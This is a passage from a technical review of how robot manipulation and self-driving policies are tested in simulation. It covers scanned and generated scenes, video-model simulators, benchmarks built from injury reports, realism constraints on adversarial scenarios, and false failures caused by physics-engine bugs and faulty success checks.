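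*SimFoundry* needs no such fine-tuning. It takes one frame from a video, estimates the depth of each point and has a VLM list the objects. It then cuts out one object, fills in the picture behind it, and repeats this until no objects are left. An image-to-3D model builds each object, and a VLM estimates its mass and friction. The system therefore copies both the room and the arrangement of the objects, although objects may shift slightly when the simulator separates any that overlap.

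Across seven tasks and five policies, the average correlation was 0.911 and the MMRV was 0.018. When the developers rebuilt their scenes with PolaRiS but without its fine-tuning step, the average correlation was more than 0.59 lower. This comparison confirms how much PolaRiS depends on that step, though it doesn't test PolaRiS as its designers intended.

Even with a high correlation, the simulated and real success rates can be far apart. The table shows three of SimFoundry's tasks.

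| Task | π0 (real, simulated) | π0.5 (real, simulated) | GR00T N1.6 (real, simulated) | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack dishes | 100%, 34% | 100%, 64% | 40%, 0% | 0.883 |
| Throw away trash | 20%, 0% | 48%, 4% | 0%, 0% | 0.910 |
| Put marker in cup | 40%, 40% | 92%, 88% | 28%, 28% | 0.995 (five policies) |

Simulation and hardware results agree very closely on the marker task. On the dish task, the simulation correctly identifies GR00T N1.6 as the weakest policy, but π0 failed in 66% of simulated runs and never failed on hardware. A tester using this simulation to look for failures would have collected many false ones.

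The correlation for the trash task depends entirely on π0.5's 4%, which is one success in 25 runs. If that run had failed, all three simulated scores would have been zero and *r* would have been undefined. Three policies are also too few for a reliable correlation, since three pairs of unrelated scores would give an *r* above 0.9 about one time in seven.

Soft objects are harder to copy because they bend. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (Zhang, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests policies on packing a plush toy, threading a rope through a clip and pushing a T-shaped block. The researchers represent a soft object as many small masses joined by springs. They film a person handling the object, and a program adjusts the springs until the simulated object moves as the real one did. They scan the scene with a phone, but the policies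 learned from the robot's own cameras, so they also correct the colours to match.

The correlations were 0.944 for the toy, 0.901 for the rope and 0.915 for the block, without any fine-tuning on simulated data. With a standard simulator, they were only 0.237 for the rope and 0.649 for the block, and the simulator could not simulate the toy well enough to test it. Leaving out the colour correction lowered the block's correlation to 0.529. Giving all the toy's springs the same stiffness lowered its correlation to 0.694. Accurate physics can therefore matter a great deal for soft objects, although it made no measurable difference in Jain and colleagues' test with rigid ones.

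The choice of policies probably raised these correlations. Zhang and colleagues included versions from different stages of training, and a high correlation is easier to get when some policies are much better than others. Each version also had only 16 to 27 runs per task, which is enough to tell good policies from bad ones but not to tell similar ones apart.

### Adding novelty with digital cousins

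An exact copy of a room tests the policy only in that room, as it was on the day of the scan. *SimFoundry* adds variety with "digital cousins", variations on a scanned scene that keep the objects usable in the same way. An object cousin might be a mug with a different handle. A scene cousin might move a spoon from beside a plate to on top of it, or add unrelated objects from a library. A task cousin gives the robot a different task with the same objects.

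To make an object cousin, a VLM divides the object into parts and suggests changes to their shape, structure or appearance. An image model redraws the object, and the VLM checks whether the result is reasonable, both in the real world and in that scene. The prompt rules out unusual objects. For example, it allows a green banana but not a red one, because unripe bananas are green.

This is a plausibility filter, applied at the point where the scene stops being a copy. Like other such filters, it can discard things that are odd but real, such as red bananas, which some supermarkets sell. This matters little for training policies, SimFoundry's main use of cousins, but an adversarial tester might want some of the rejected objects.

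The developers also tested policies on unfamiliar objects, in simulation and on hardware. The policies in the next table were trained in simulation using only copies of the original objects.

| Task and robot | Simulation: original, unseen objects | Hardware: original, unseen objects |
|---|---|---|
| Put pot on stove, two arms | 85%, 17% | 91%, 14% |
| Stack dishes, two arms | 83%, 43% | 39%, 21% |
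| Throw away trash, two arms | 97%, 97% | 0%, 2% |
| Stack dishes, one arm | 80%, 64% | 88%, 88% |

For the pot, the simulated cousins correctly predicted that new objects would cause failures. In the one-armed dish task, they predicted a drop in success that didn't happen. In the trash task, the policy succeeded nearly every time in simulation and almost never on hardware, so varying the object revealed nothing about the real problem. The unseen objects in simulation weren't copies of the real ones, so these results show whether a type of change causes failures, not whether a particular object does.

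### Editing what the robot's cameras see

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the physics simulator with a video generator. The generator is Veo 2, Google's video model, fine-tuned on recordings of robots. It takes the current images from a robot's four cameras and a sequence of planned arm positions, and generates the video that should follow. The policy chooses its next movements from the generated images, and the model continues the video from there. After eight seconds, a person judges whether the robot succeeded.

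The team creates a new test from a real overhead camera image and a written description of a change. An image editor makes the change, and another version of Veo generates matching views for the other three cameras. The earlier system RoboART also edits robot images, but it makes its predictions without running the policy through a whole episode.

The team checked the predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots. In unedited scenes, the generated videos ranked eight versions of a policy well but underestimated their success rates. The edits to the other scenes introduced a coloured cloth as the background, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. The team then reproduced the edited scenes on real tables as closely as they could.

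For the best policy, the videos predicted that the toys would do the least harm, the cloth more, and the unfamiliar object the most. The hardware trials broadly confirmed this, with a correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06. With only four points, a correlation that high would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. Still, this experiment tests the edits themselves, whereas the correlations for PolaRiS come from copies of real scenes.

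The team also used edits to look for dangerous behaviour. A language model proposed scenes and requests, and a critic kept only those that contained a hazard, involved some ambiguity and could be recognised as dangerous only from the image and the request together. The team wasn't interested in requests such as pouring bleach on an electronic device, because a separate safety check could refuse those without running the policy.

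In one test, a robot asked to grab a red block quickly touched a person's hand with its gripper. In another, the robot closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors. When Choromanski and colleagues set up these scenes with props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way. This shows that edited images can reveal real dangers, but a few examples aren't enough to estimate what share of the predicted dangers would be real.

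Video generators also make a kind of mistake that physics simulators don't. In one of the team's videos, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. The generators also depict contact with small objects unreliably. A search that kept only the worst outcomes would tend to select videos with such errors, so a person would have to watch each video before counting it as a robot failure.

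### Turning injury reports into tests

Accident records can suggest dangers that nobody thought to put in a scene. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduces ASIMOV, a benchmark based partly on a US injury database. The database collects reports from a sample of about 100 hospitals, and its 2023 data contains 338,265 cases. The descriptions are very short. One describes a 19-year-old man who grabbed a hot flat iron, and another describes a 56-year-old woman who cut her finger while cleaning kitchen tongs.

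For each injury, a language model writes a scenario of how it might have happened, from the injured person's point of view. The model then adds actions that would make the injury more or less likely. In one of the resulting tests, a man is slicing carrots on a mandoline, and the model under test is asked whether forgetting to use the guard is undesirable.

Another part of ASIMOV starts with pictures from homes and offices, taken by robots or by people wearing cameras. A VLM suggests something dangerous to add, and an image model draws it in. One edited picture has a chainsaw on a table. Starting from a picture of a real table doesn't make a chainsaw any more likely to be there.

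Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, added more checks in ASIMOV-2.0. One model writes a scenario, a second critiques it, partly on how closely it follows the hospital report, and the first revises it. Five people then answer questions about each scenario, and the team drops scenarios where their answers differ too much. The result is 319 written scenarios and 287 generated videos, 94 of which show a realistic injury.

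One of the reports describes a three-year-old with a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The test asks which injury is most likely, how severe it would be, and whether telling the grandmother would reduce the risk. A robot could answer all of these questions correctly and still knock the pill case onto the floor, because they test whether a model recognises danger, not how a robot moves. To test movement, someone would have to turn the report into a physical scene and invent the room, the furniture and the position of every object.

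The table shows how much of each kind of test comes from the real world.

| Work | Taken from a real place or record | Supplied by a model or a person |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | The room, the robot's appearance, the photographed sides of objects | Hidden sides of objects, their placement, masses and friction |
| *SimFoundry* | The arrangement and visible sides of objects | Hidden sides, masses and friction, and every change in a cousin |
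| Zhang and colleagues (soft objects) | The scene's appearance and how the objects move when handled | The starting positions |
| Choromanski and colleagues | The original camera image | The edit, the other views of the edited scene and everything that happens next |
| Sermanet and colleagues, Jindal and colleagues (injury tests) | Basic facts about the person and the injury | The rest of the setting, the possible actions and any video |

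### Average agreement and individual failures

Adversarial testing searches for individual scenes, and a correlation between average scores reveals little about those. Suppose a policy fails in 20 of 100 scenes in simulation and in 20 of the same 100 on hardware, so its average scores match. If the two sets of failures were unrelated, only about four scenes would appear in both, and a team that repaired all 20 simulated failures would fix only about four real ones. Even if this were true of every policy in the comparison, *r* could still be 1.

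The correlations for *SimFoundry* can't rule this out. Its developers matched the range of starting positions between simulation and hardware but deliberately didn't match every position, since their aim was to compare overall performance.

A search for failures may also exploit flaws in the scan. When SimFoundry rebuilt a table with PolaRiS, the scanned surface was slightly uneven, which affected a marker that could roll. Adding an invisible flat surface fixed this. A small bump would barely change an average over many starting positions, but a search could put the marker on it every time.

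Building scenes from real places lets testers go back and check the failures they find. A tester who finds a failure with scissors on the counter of a scanned room can put real scissors there and repeat the test. Choromanski and colleagues did much the same with cloths and soft toys. To check a failure in a kitchen that a language model invented, the tester would first have to build the kitchen. Checking every failure would still be too slow, but checking a random sample from each type of edit would show which types to trust.

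### Places that nobody scanned

Scans can reveal problems only in the places someone chose to scan. Jain and colleagues used six test scenes at two institutions. SimFoundry assumes everything rests on a single flat surface, which excludes most cupboards and shelves. A scan also records only one moment, so a scan of a kitchen on a sunny morning contains no evening shadows and perhaps no dirty dishes.

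A larger and more random sample would solve part of this problem. A company that scanned 300 randomly chosen kitchens at random times, before anyone could tidy them, would have a 95% chance of recording at least one example of anything present in 1% of kitchens. At 20 minutes per kitchen, the scans would take 100 hours, plus travel. Counting how often each arrangement occurred would also give the company the estimates of *p*(*s*) that ranking methods need.

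Rare scenes would still be a problem, but a limited one. If the thousand rare kinds discussed earlier came up as often in scans as in episodes, 300 scans would have only a 3% chance of including any particular kind, but about 30 of the scans would contain a rare scene of some kind. The company would miss most of the rare kinds but still get a fair sample of what rare scenes are like.

### Human accidents and robot accidents

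Injury records depend on both how often people encounter a situation and how often they get hurt in it. Robots can differ greatly from people in how often they encounter a situation and how often they fail in it. People almost never go to hospital after taking a mug from a crowded counter, so the records contain few such cases, yet clutter more than halved the success rate of every policy that Guru and colleagues tested. The records also include accidents that can't happen to a robot, such as swallowing a pill.

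Both teams also rebalanced the data so that a few frequent injuries wouldn't dominate. This makes the test more varied, but the share of burns or falls in the benchmark no longer reflects even human accidents. Anyone who wants those frequencies has to return to the hospital data.

Engineers who test self-driving cars have faced a similar question, and some also build simulations from crash reports. For *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios*, Song, Engström and Runeson (2023) interviewed 13 practitioners from seven companies in Sweden. One who worked on sensors considered a scenario critical if it makes the system malfunction, such as when a sensor fails to detect an object. Another said a team can't know whether a scenario is critical before testing it. If they are right, danger depends partly on the system, so records of human accidents can't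 identify every situation that is dangerous for a machine.

The same interviews also support using records. One engineer said that expert-written scenarios are a good foundation but soon reach a limit in what they cover. Another pointed out that experts don't know everything about real traffic and that their own experience shapes how they see risk. Hospital reports are one way to extend that coverage, because they include accidents a tester would probably never imagine.

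Jindal and colleagues add that waiting for reports of accidents caused by robots isn't a good alternative. There are few such reports, and each one may mean that someone has already been hurt.

Human records are also more useful for estimating harm than how often a robot will fail. Boiling water burns people in much the same way whether a person or a robot spills it. For the scene with a kettle against a mug, hospital data could help estimate *h*(*s*), the average harm, and a random sample of scanned kitchens could help estimate *p*(*s*). The team would still have to run the policy to find out how often the arm knocks the kettle over.

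## How many failures are lost when scenes must be realistic

Shape limits, plausibility filters and scanned rooms all exclude some scenes in which a policy would have failed. A tester can measure this loss by repeating the same search with increasingly strict realism requirements and counting the failures that remain. For example, when Goel and colleagues limited how far a shape could bend, the drop in grasping success was about a quarter smaller than without the limit. The tester also needs to know which failures disappeared, since some may have been impossible for any policy to avoid.

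### A formula that puts a price on realism

Agarwal and Chinchali (2022), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control*, put the conflict into a single formula. This is early work, and the robot is simpler than a VLA: a neural network turns a camera image into waypoints, and a conventional controller follows them. An adversary alters the image to minimise

*L* = −*J*(*ν̄*) + *κ* × ‖*ν* − *ν̄*‖²

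Here *ν* is the list of numbers that an image generator turns into the original scene, and *ν̄* is the altered list. *J* is the control cost, which rises when the robot has to swerve or strays from its path. The last term is the squared distance between the two lists. Comparing pixels would work less well, because two pictures of nearly the same scene can differ in most of their pixels.

The weight *κ* sets the penalty for moving away from the original scene. If each unit of distance *d* adds *g* to the control cost, the adversary maximizes *g* × *d* − *κ* × *d*² by choosing *d* = *g*/(2*κ*), which adds *g*²/(2*κ*) to the control cost. Doubling *κ* then halves both the change to the scene and the added control cost. The actual program keeps the image with the highest control cost found during the search, so *κ* guides the search but isn't used to choose the final image.

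In one simulated task, a Panda arm had to pick up a blue ball while avoiding red boxes. The adversary moved the boxes around the ball and made the ball smaller. In a flight simulator, an aircraft taxied along a runway, and the adversary blurred the centre line much as fog would. Agarwal and Chinchali then retrained the networks on the altered images. This lowered the control cost in unfamiliar scenes by 29.1% for the arm and 36.2% for the aircraft, compared with training on random changes in brightness, contrast and blur. Training on the altered images gave slightly worse results on the original test images.

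These comparisons suggest that failures found under a realism penalty are useful for training. They don't show how many failures are lost to the penalty, because they compare training methods rather than values of *κ*. The penalty also measures closeness to one particular image. An image of a runway at night is far from an image of the same runway in the afternoon, although both are realistic.

### Excluding crashes that no driver could avoid

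Researchers who test self-driving cars have measured this trade-off in more detail. Their adversary is usually another vehicle that could ram the tested car, so they first need to know whether the tested car could have avoided the collision.

Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, use the "largest feasible region", the set of situations from which some way of driving avoids a collision. For a situation *s*, they define

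*V*\*(*s*) = min over *π* of max over *t* of *h*(*sₜ*)

where *π* is a way of driving and *t* is time. The function *h* is −1 while the tested car keeps more than a set distance from other vehicles, and a large positive number when it gets closer. The formula takes the worst moment of each possible drive and then chooses the drive whose worst moment is best. If *V*\* is zero or less, at least one driver could stay clear throughout.

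Nobody can try every way of driving, so the team trained a network to estimate *V*\* from drives by several driving programs. Data from one program would show only which situations that program can escape. The adversary is rewarded for getting in the way only if the tested car is inside the region and will still be there at the next step; otherwise, it learns to reduce the danger.

At simulated junctions in one town, an adversary without a realism constraint caused collisions in 37.5% of runs, while one with the constraint caused them in 5%. In a second town, the rates were 30% without the constraint and 5.71% with it. The constraint therefore removed more than four-fifths of the collisions in each town, though the constrained adversary still caused more near misses than ordinary traffic did.

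Some of the lost collisions were probably worth keeping. Chen and colleagues tested two driving programs, Expert and PlanT, against the same adversaries. In the first town, the unconstrained adversary made Expert crash in 36% of runs and PlanT in 61%. If the two programs faced similar traffic, both would have crashed whenever a crash was unavoidable. At most about 36% of runs would then have had unavoidable crashes, and in at least another 25% PlanT crashed where a better driver would not have. Against the constrained adversary, PlanT crashed in only 10% of runs, so the constraint would have cut its avoidable crashes from at least 25% of runs to at most 10%.

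The estimated region may be too cautious because it treats coming within a set distance of another vehicle as a violation, even without a crash. The region also changes with the training settings, which the team attributes mainly to limited data. The constraint doesn't make the adversary realistic either, since its vehicles often break traffic rules.

### A measured curve for driving

*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines a feasible region with a model of realistic driving. The model learns from recorded traffic to predict a vehicle's next move, choosing among 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning rate. Twice a second, the program takes the adversary's *n* most probable moves and picks the one that brings it closest to the tested car without making a crash unavoidable. A smaller *n* makes the realism requirement stricter.

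| Moves allowed (*n*) | Crashes if the tested car doesn't react | Success of a planner that reacts | Difference from recorded speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80.5% | 80.1% | 0.517 |
| 50 | 79.4% | 81.7% | 0.495 |
| 20 | 76.1% | 86.5% | 0.161 |
| 10 | 20.3% | 90.1% | 0.153 |

The last column is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is 0 when they are identical. Reducing *n* from 100 to 20 cut the divergence by more than two-thirds and lowered the crash rate by only 4.4 points. Reducing *n* from 20 to 10 removed almost three-quarters of the remaining crashes but barely improved realism.

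The crash column describes a car that follows its recorded path whatever happens, so it measures whether the adversary gets in the way. A tester looking for weaknesses in the planner would care more about how often the planner fails. It failed in 19.9% of scenarios at *n* = 100, 13.5% at 20 and 9.9% at 10, so failures halved over the whole range without a sudden drop.

Removing the feasibility constraint raised the crash rate of the car that doesn't react from 76.1% to 82.7%, but lowered the planner's success rate from 86.5% to 52.7%. In a good test, a car that doesn't react crashes and a competent driver avoids crashing. With the constraint, at least 62.6% of the scenarios must meet both conditions, since 76.1% and 86.5% add up to 162.6%. Without it, at most 52.7% can. The constraint therefore produced a larger share of good tests despite causing fewer crashes. But a crash by one planner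 doesn't prove that every driver would have crashed, so the constraint may also have removed some scenarios that expose real weaknesses.

Yang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AuthSim*, found almost no loss in collisions when they encouraged the adversary to stay where the tested car could still avoid it by braking hard after a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. In 1,000 scenarios, this adversary produced 287 collisions, compared with 290 for one trained to minimise the time to collision. The team counts a collision as valid if the tested car hit the other vehicle, which was true of 270 collisions with the *AuthSim* adversary and 222 with the other.

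This standard concerns blame, and a valid collision may still be unavoidable. In the lane-change collisions, the adversary cut in 7.22 metres ahead on average and the crash followed 0.75 seconds later, so the gap was closing at roughly 9.6 metres per second. Losing that much speed at the simulation's braking limit takes more than 11 metres, so braking alone would probably not have prevented a typical crash. Yang and colleagues used assumed rates for vehicles entering each zone, because detailed traffic data were hard to obtain.

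### Whether the harsher scenes are worth keeping

If extreme scenes reveal important weaknesses, training on them should produce better drivers. *RCG* tested this with two existing generators, CAT and SEAL, which choose an adversary's path largely by how close it comes to a collision or how sharply the tested car must react. It replaced their scores with one learned from traffic recordings and real crash videos, which favours paths that resemble unsafe behaviour.

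In the table, a lower success rate against an adversary means its scenes are harsher. The last column measures how unrealistic the adversary's acceleration is.

| Adversary | Drivers' success against it | Average success after training on it | Acceleration distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 36.1% | not applicable |
| GOOSE | 42.1% | 31.2% | 0.617 |
| CAT | 32.1% | 36.8% | 0.291 |
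| CAT with the crash-based score | 39.2% | 40.4% | 0.281 |
| SEAL | 33.2% | 39.8% | 0.160 |
| SEAL with the crash-based score | 39.1% | 42.8% | 0.117 |

Using the crash-based score lost about a tenth of the failures but produced better drivers. Training on CAT's harsher scenes improved success by only 0.7 points over training with no adversary. GOOSE, a third generator, made drivers worse, although its scenes were easier than CAT's. GOOSE's adversaries had by far the least realistic acceleration, which may explain why.

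The evidence is only suggestive. Each method was trained four times, and success in a given test often varied by several points between runs. The average gains from the crash-based score were 3.6 points for CAT and 3.0 for SEAL. The study's headline figure of 9.2% is a relative improvement.

The acceleration distance is a Wasserstein distance, like the one Ahn and colleagues used. To calculate the simplest form, the tester sorts both sets of values, pairs them in order and averages the gaps. If a recorded car accelerates at 0, 1 and 2 metres per second squared and the adversary at 0, 1 and 5, the gaps are 0, 0 and 3, and the distance is 1. *RCG* also applied the measure to yaw, the direction a vehicle points, but all the adversaries scored almost the same.

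The measure doesn't account for when or why a vehicle accelerates. A driver who brakes hard for a child and one who brakes hard on an empty road get the same score. The researchers therefore call it a rough proxy and also examine the kinds of collision each method produces.

The evaluation deliberately did not penalise an adversary for leaving the road, although SEAL's did. Vehicles in the crash videos often left the road, for example when a driver swerved to avoid someone, so a penalty would have made some of the most realistic accident behaviour look unrealistic.

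### Why ordinary data makes accidents look unrealistic

A realism score learned from ordinary recordings has the same problem. Suppose one episode in 100,000 ends in a crash, and a vehicle leaves the road shortly before a fifth of crashes but in only one in 100,000 safe episodes. The probability of leaving the road is then

0.2 × 0.00001 + 0.00001 × 0.99999 ≈ 0.000012

or about one in 83,000. A model that scores behaviour by its probability will rate this as highly unrealistic. Yet when a vehicle does leave the road, the chance of a crash is about one in six, compared with one in 100,000 overall. The score penalises the behaviour because it is rare, and its rarity is also what makes it such a strong warning sign.

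A measure of acceleration can also make the opposite error, rating steady driving as normal even when the driver should have stopped. *RCG* labelled 117 manoeuvres in the crash videos as unsafe, and in 83 of them the driver neither braked nor swerved.

*StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) steers a video generator towards an outcome described in words, such as a collision, while a second objective keeps the result plausible. A driving model that had not trained on collisions could not produce them even with steering, but a version trained on collision videos could. A tester who relied on the first model would find no collisions, however common they were on real roads.

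For robot arms, Seo and colleagues trained the generator on both successful and failed attempts. With steering, it predicted 94 of 100 known failures, up from 54 without steering. This test couldn't measure false alarms because every case was a failure. In a simpler driving problem where the researchers knew the right answers, removing the plausibility objective led the model to predict failures that could not happen. They caution that "plausible" here means supported by the model, which may be wrong about physics.

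A robotics team can lose failures before it starts searching for them. If operators delete recordings of dropped mugs, or never record a person reaching across the arm, a realism model trained on that collection will treat those events as unrealistic. Adding failed attempts and near misses would help, but the team would then have to correct for how often it included them.

### What carries over to robot arms

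The reasons for checking that driving scenes are solvable also apply to robot scenes, but the effect may be smaller. A driving adversary keeps acting throughout the run, whereas a tester who arranges a kitchen usually stops before the robot starts. The scene can still be unsolvable, for instance because a mug is out of reach, but no adversary is there to force the robot into a collision. Where people move around the robot, the problem is much closer to driving.

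A feasible region is also harder to estimate for a robot arm than for a car. Braking distances give a good first estimate for a car, but whether an arm can lift a wet mug depends on friction, grip and the shape of the handle. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, use a simpler rule. They run a policy four times in each scene and count the scene as useful only if the policy both fails and succeeds across those runs. A success proves that the scene is solvable and provides an example for retraining.

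This rule discards some valuable scenes. If a policy fails a scene 90% of the time, it has about a two-thirds chance of failing all four attempts, and the scene is then discarded. The rule also discards every scene that this policy can never solve but a better one could. Chen and colleagues ask whether any driver could escape, which in principle keeps more scenes.

Zhao and colleagues come close to measuring how failures vary with realism for robot arms. They varied object positions, cameras, lighting and colours in LIBERO. Small random changes caused few failures in the two stronger policies. When they sampled evenly from the whole permitted range, the policies failed every time in most scenes. Of 800 scenes per policy, an average of 0 were useful for π0-FAST, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and 179 for π0.5. Allowing stranger scenes therefore produced more failures but few useful ones, especially for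 the weaker policies.

The retraining results partly agree with those from driving. For two of the three policies, retraining on scenes from a search that only maximised failures gave lower average success than retraining on small random changes (45.5% against 49.4% for π0-FAST, and 64.8% against 70.1% for OpenVLA-OFT). For π0.5, it gave higher success (79.1% against 68.7%). A search that also rewarded variety did best for all three. Training on scenes from the whole range did not harm π0.5 either, with average success of 75.7%. For robot arms, too little variety in the training scenes may do more harm than strange scenes do.

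Requiring realistic scenes may also exclude fewer failures for robot arms, because current policies fail in ordinary scenes. In one *WorldFailBench* (2026) example, moving a cup's starting position by four centimetres reduced a policy's success from 100% to 0%. A search limited to realistic scenes could still find this failure. However, the paper selects such examples to show where failures begin, so most small changes will have less effect.

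Closeness to the training data is a poor measure of realism. *HLO-AMP* (2026) tested a humanoid robot that carries boxes and normally succeeds about 81% of the time. With boxes up to 15% larger or smaller than those in training, it kept 87% to 99% of that success rate. When the difference was 30%, it kept only 65% to 75% of that rate, so it failed in roughly 40% to 48% of episodes. A tester who stayed within 15% would miss many of these failures, although a box 30% larger than those in training is not unusual.

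Requiring images to look real also excludes few failures. *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) found that almost imperceptible changes to camera images could make policies fail nearly every time in some sets of tasks. But a program has to compute those changes, so they are very unlikely to arise by chance in a kitchen. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) notes that researchers studying visual attacks have given limited attention to how natural the altered patches look.

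None of these manipulation studies plots failures against people's judgements of realism or how often the scenes occur. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) has 8,000 test cases that passed automated checks for stability, visibility and unwanted contact. It says these checks don't establish whether people would find the scenes natural or whether a robot could complete every task. Its human review is unfinished.

A team could measure how many failures are lost as the realism requirement tightens by repeating one search under several limits on how far objects can be moved, such as 5, 10, 20 and 40 centimetres. At each limit, it would count the distinct failures, use a planner to check which scenes are solvable, and compare the arrangements with a random sample of real kitchens. It would also need to repeat the measurement for each new policy. An arm that fails on crowded counters will fail in many realistic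 scenes, but once it handles those, a larger share of its remaining failures will be in scenes that a strict realism requirement excludes.

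## Whether failures found in simulation recur on physical robots

A scene can meet every realism requirement and still produce a failure that no physical robot would have, because the simulator modeled the physics incorrectly or the scoring program marked a success as a failure. A policy can also complete a task in simulation and then fail in the same scene with a real arm. A false failure wastes some engineering time, but a real failure that simulation misses may first appear when a customer uses the robot.

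Two fractions measure these errors when a team runs the same scenes in simulation and on hardware:

precision = failures in both / all failures in simulation

recall = failures in both / all failures on hardware

Suppose a robot is tested in the same 100 scenes in simulation and on hardware. It fails in 20 scenes in simulation and 30 on hardware, including 15 where it fails in both. Precision is 75%, so a quarter of the simulated failures do not recur on hardware. Recall is 50%, so a team that fixed every failure found in simulation would still leave half of the hardware failures unfixed.

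Precision, the fraction of predicted failures that recur on the physical robot, means little without the robot's overall failure rate. If the robot fails in 70% of the scenes, a program that labelled scenes as failures at random would also have a precision of about 70%. The plugs and bottles that Goel and colleagues printed show that simulated failures can recur on hardware, but we can't estimate precision or the overall failure rate from a handful of chosen objects.

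### Failures that the physics engine causes

*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear false failure from RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. LingBot-VA, a policy that predicts future video along with its actions, puts a can in a basket and lets go. Within one 4-millisecond physics step, the can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although no part of the robot is touching it. The can flies out and the benchmark records a failure.

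SIMUGUARD records the position, speed and contacts of every object at each simulation step to find sudden jumps. It selects objects that touched something in the last 40 milliseconds, changed speed sharply within one step and then travelled at least 4 centimetres. Next, it discards motion that gravity could explain. An object that falls 10 centimetres reaches about 1.4 metres per second, so the tool keeps the event only if the object moved at more than 1.5 times that speed. Finally, it discards motion that the robot caused through another object, such as the movement of bread in a basket that the robot's base pushes.

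The can flew because of a fixed threshold in PhysX, the physics engine that RoboTwin uses. The engine builds a thin basket wall from small pieces, and RoboTwin's version mishandles very small triangles when it calculates distances. It calculates that the can is about 20 millimetres inside the wall, when the two are typically 15 millimetres apart. It then removes the whole overlap in one step, and moving 21.5 millimetres in 4 milliseconds takes a speed of 5.4 metres per second.

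To find out whether such an event decided an episode, the tool rebuilds the scene from its random seed and replays the robot's recorded commands. The replay matches the original exactly until a tenth of a second before the event. The tool then lowers the maximum speed at which the engine may push the affected object out of an overlap, setting it to 1 metre per second for a fraction of a second. Nothing else changes, so any difference in the outcome must come from the lower limit.

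LingBot-VA failed 44 times on five RoboTwin tasks with thin-walled containers, and 40 of those failures contained such an event. In the replays, 21 of the 40 succeeded, so the simulator caused nearly half of the failures on these tasks. The events also produced false successes, because a can may land back in the basket after the engine throws it. Ten of the 19 successful episodes with an event failed on replay. Correcting both kinds of error raised the success rate from 83.1% to 87.3%. When Zhou and colleagues applied the same limit to 133 episodes without an event, no outcome changed.

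The replays may understate how many of the failures the simulator caused. LingBot-VA chose its later movements after the can had flown away, but in the replay the arm makes those movements with the can still in the basket. New runs in a repaired engine avoid this problem. With a smaller threshold, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 runs, up from 89, and none of the new runs contained an event. HyVLA, a VLA, succeeded in 290 of 300 runs, up from 269. LingBot-VA's success on 39 other tasks hardly changed, so the repair didn't simply make everything easier.

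An adversarial search is especially likely to find errors of this kind, because it returns to any scene that reliably makes the policy fail. Zhou and colleagues placed the can at 300 resting positions near the one in the example, with no robot present, and PhysX threw it in 91% of them. Such a failure would pass both checks that Shi and colleagues recommend, which are rerunning it with fresh random seeds and testing neighbouring scenes. MuJoCo, the engine LIBERO uses, threw the can in only 5% of the positions, so a rerun in a second engine would probably have exposed the error.

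False failures can also remove solvable scenes from a test. RoboTwin first runs a scripted controller that knows where the objects are, and it scores the policy only in scenes where that controller succeeds. In the can task, the controller failed in 22 scenes. Sixteen of those failures contained an event, and 13 of the 16 became successes on replay, so RoboTwin had discarded at least 13 solvable scenes. Any team that uses a planner to check solvability takes the same risk.

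Repairing the engine changed the ranking of five models to match their order on a real robot. The original engine had ranked HyVLA first. Chance may have affected the top places in the new ranking, because HyVLA succeeded in 94 of its first 100 runs in the repaired engine and 196 of another 200, which puts it very close overall to LingBot-VA's 98%. On RoboDojo, a benchmark with both simulated and real tests, correcting the scores did not change the order of the eight models, and the rank correlation with their real success rates stayed at 0.81.

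These events are also much rarer elsewhere, occurring in 12 of LingBot-VA's 146 failures on RoboTwin's other 45 tasks and in 2 of 400 LIBERO episodes. The detector's output also needs human review. Engineers agreed with 37 of its 40 detections in the can task, but with fewer than a third of those they checked on RoboLab and RoboDojo.

### Wrong verdicts from success checks

Even when a simulator's physics are correct, the code that decides whether the robot succeeded may be wrong. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, audited this code in RoboTwin, RoboDojo and RoboCasa365, a benchmark of household tasks. For each task, a language-model agent compared the instruction with the code, proposed situations where the two would disagree, and built them in the simulator. A separate vision-language model then judged pictures of the result without seeing the code.

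The audit covered 142 tasks and found 61 defects in 49 of them. Two human annotators confirmed every defect. In 21 of the defects, the check rejected a robot that had done what the instruction asked. For example, one instruction was to pick up two bottles, but the check also required both to be at the centre of the table. In the other 40, the check accepted an unfinished task. One check counted a computer mouse as placed on a stand while the gripper was still holding it 21 centimetres above the stand.

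Such defects lower both precision and recall, since rejecting a completed task creates a false failure and accepting an unfinished one hides a real failure. Song and colleagues repaired the checks and rescored the same runs of released policies. On RoboDojo, 13% of the recorded failures of a policy called VPP were actually successes, and correcting them raised its success rate from 30.0% to 39.1%. On RoboCasa365, most errors were failures recorded as successes, which made up as much as 12.5% of a policy's recorded successes.

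Repairing the success checks did not change any policy's rank on the three benchmarks, and for most policies it changed fewer than 6% of the verdicts. The errors on single tasks were much larger. On a bell-pressing task, X-VLA's measured success rate fell from 95% to 20% after the repair, because the original check accepted a gripper that stopped above the bell. An adversarial search using the original check would have found hardly any failures on that task, even though the policy failed most of the time.

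### Policies that fail in every scene

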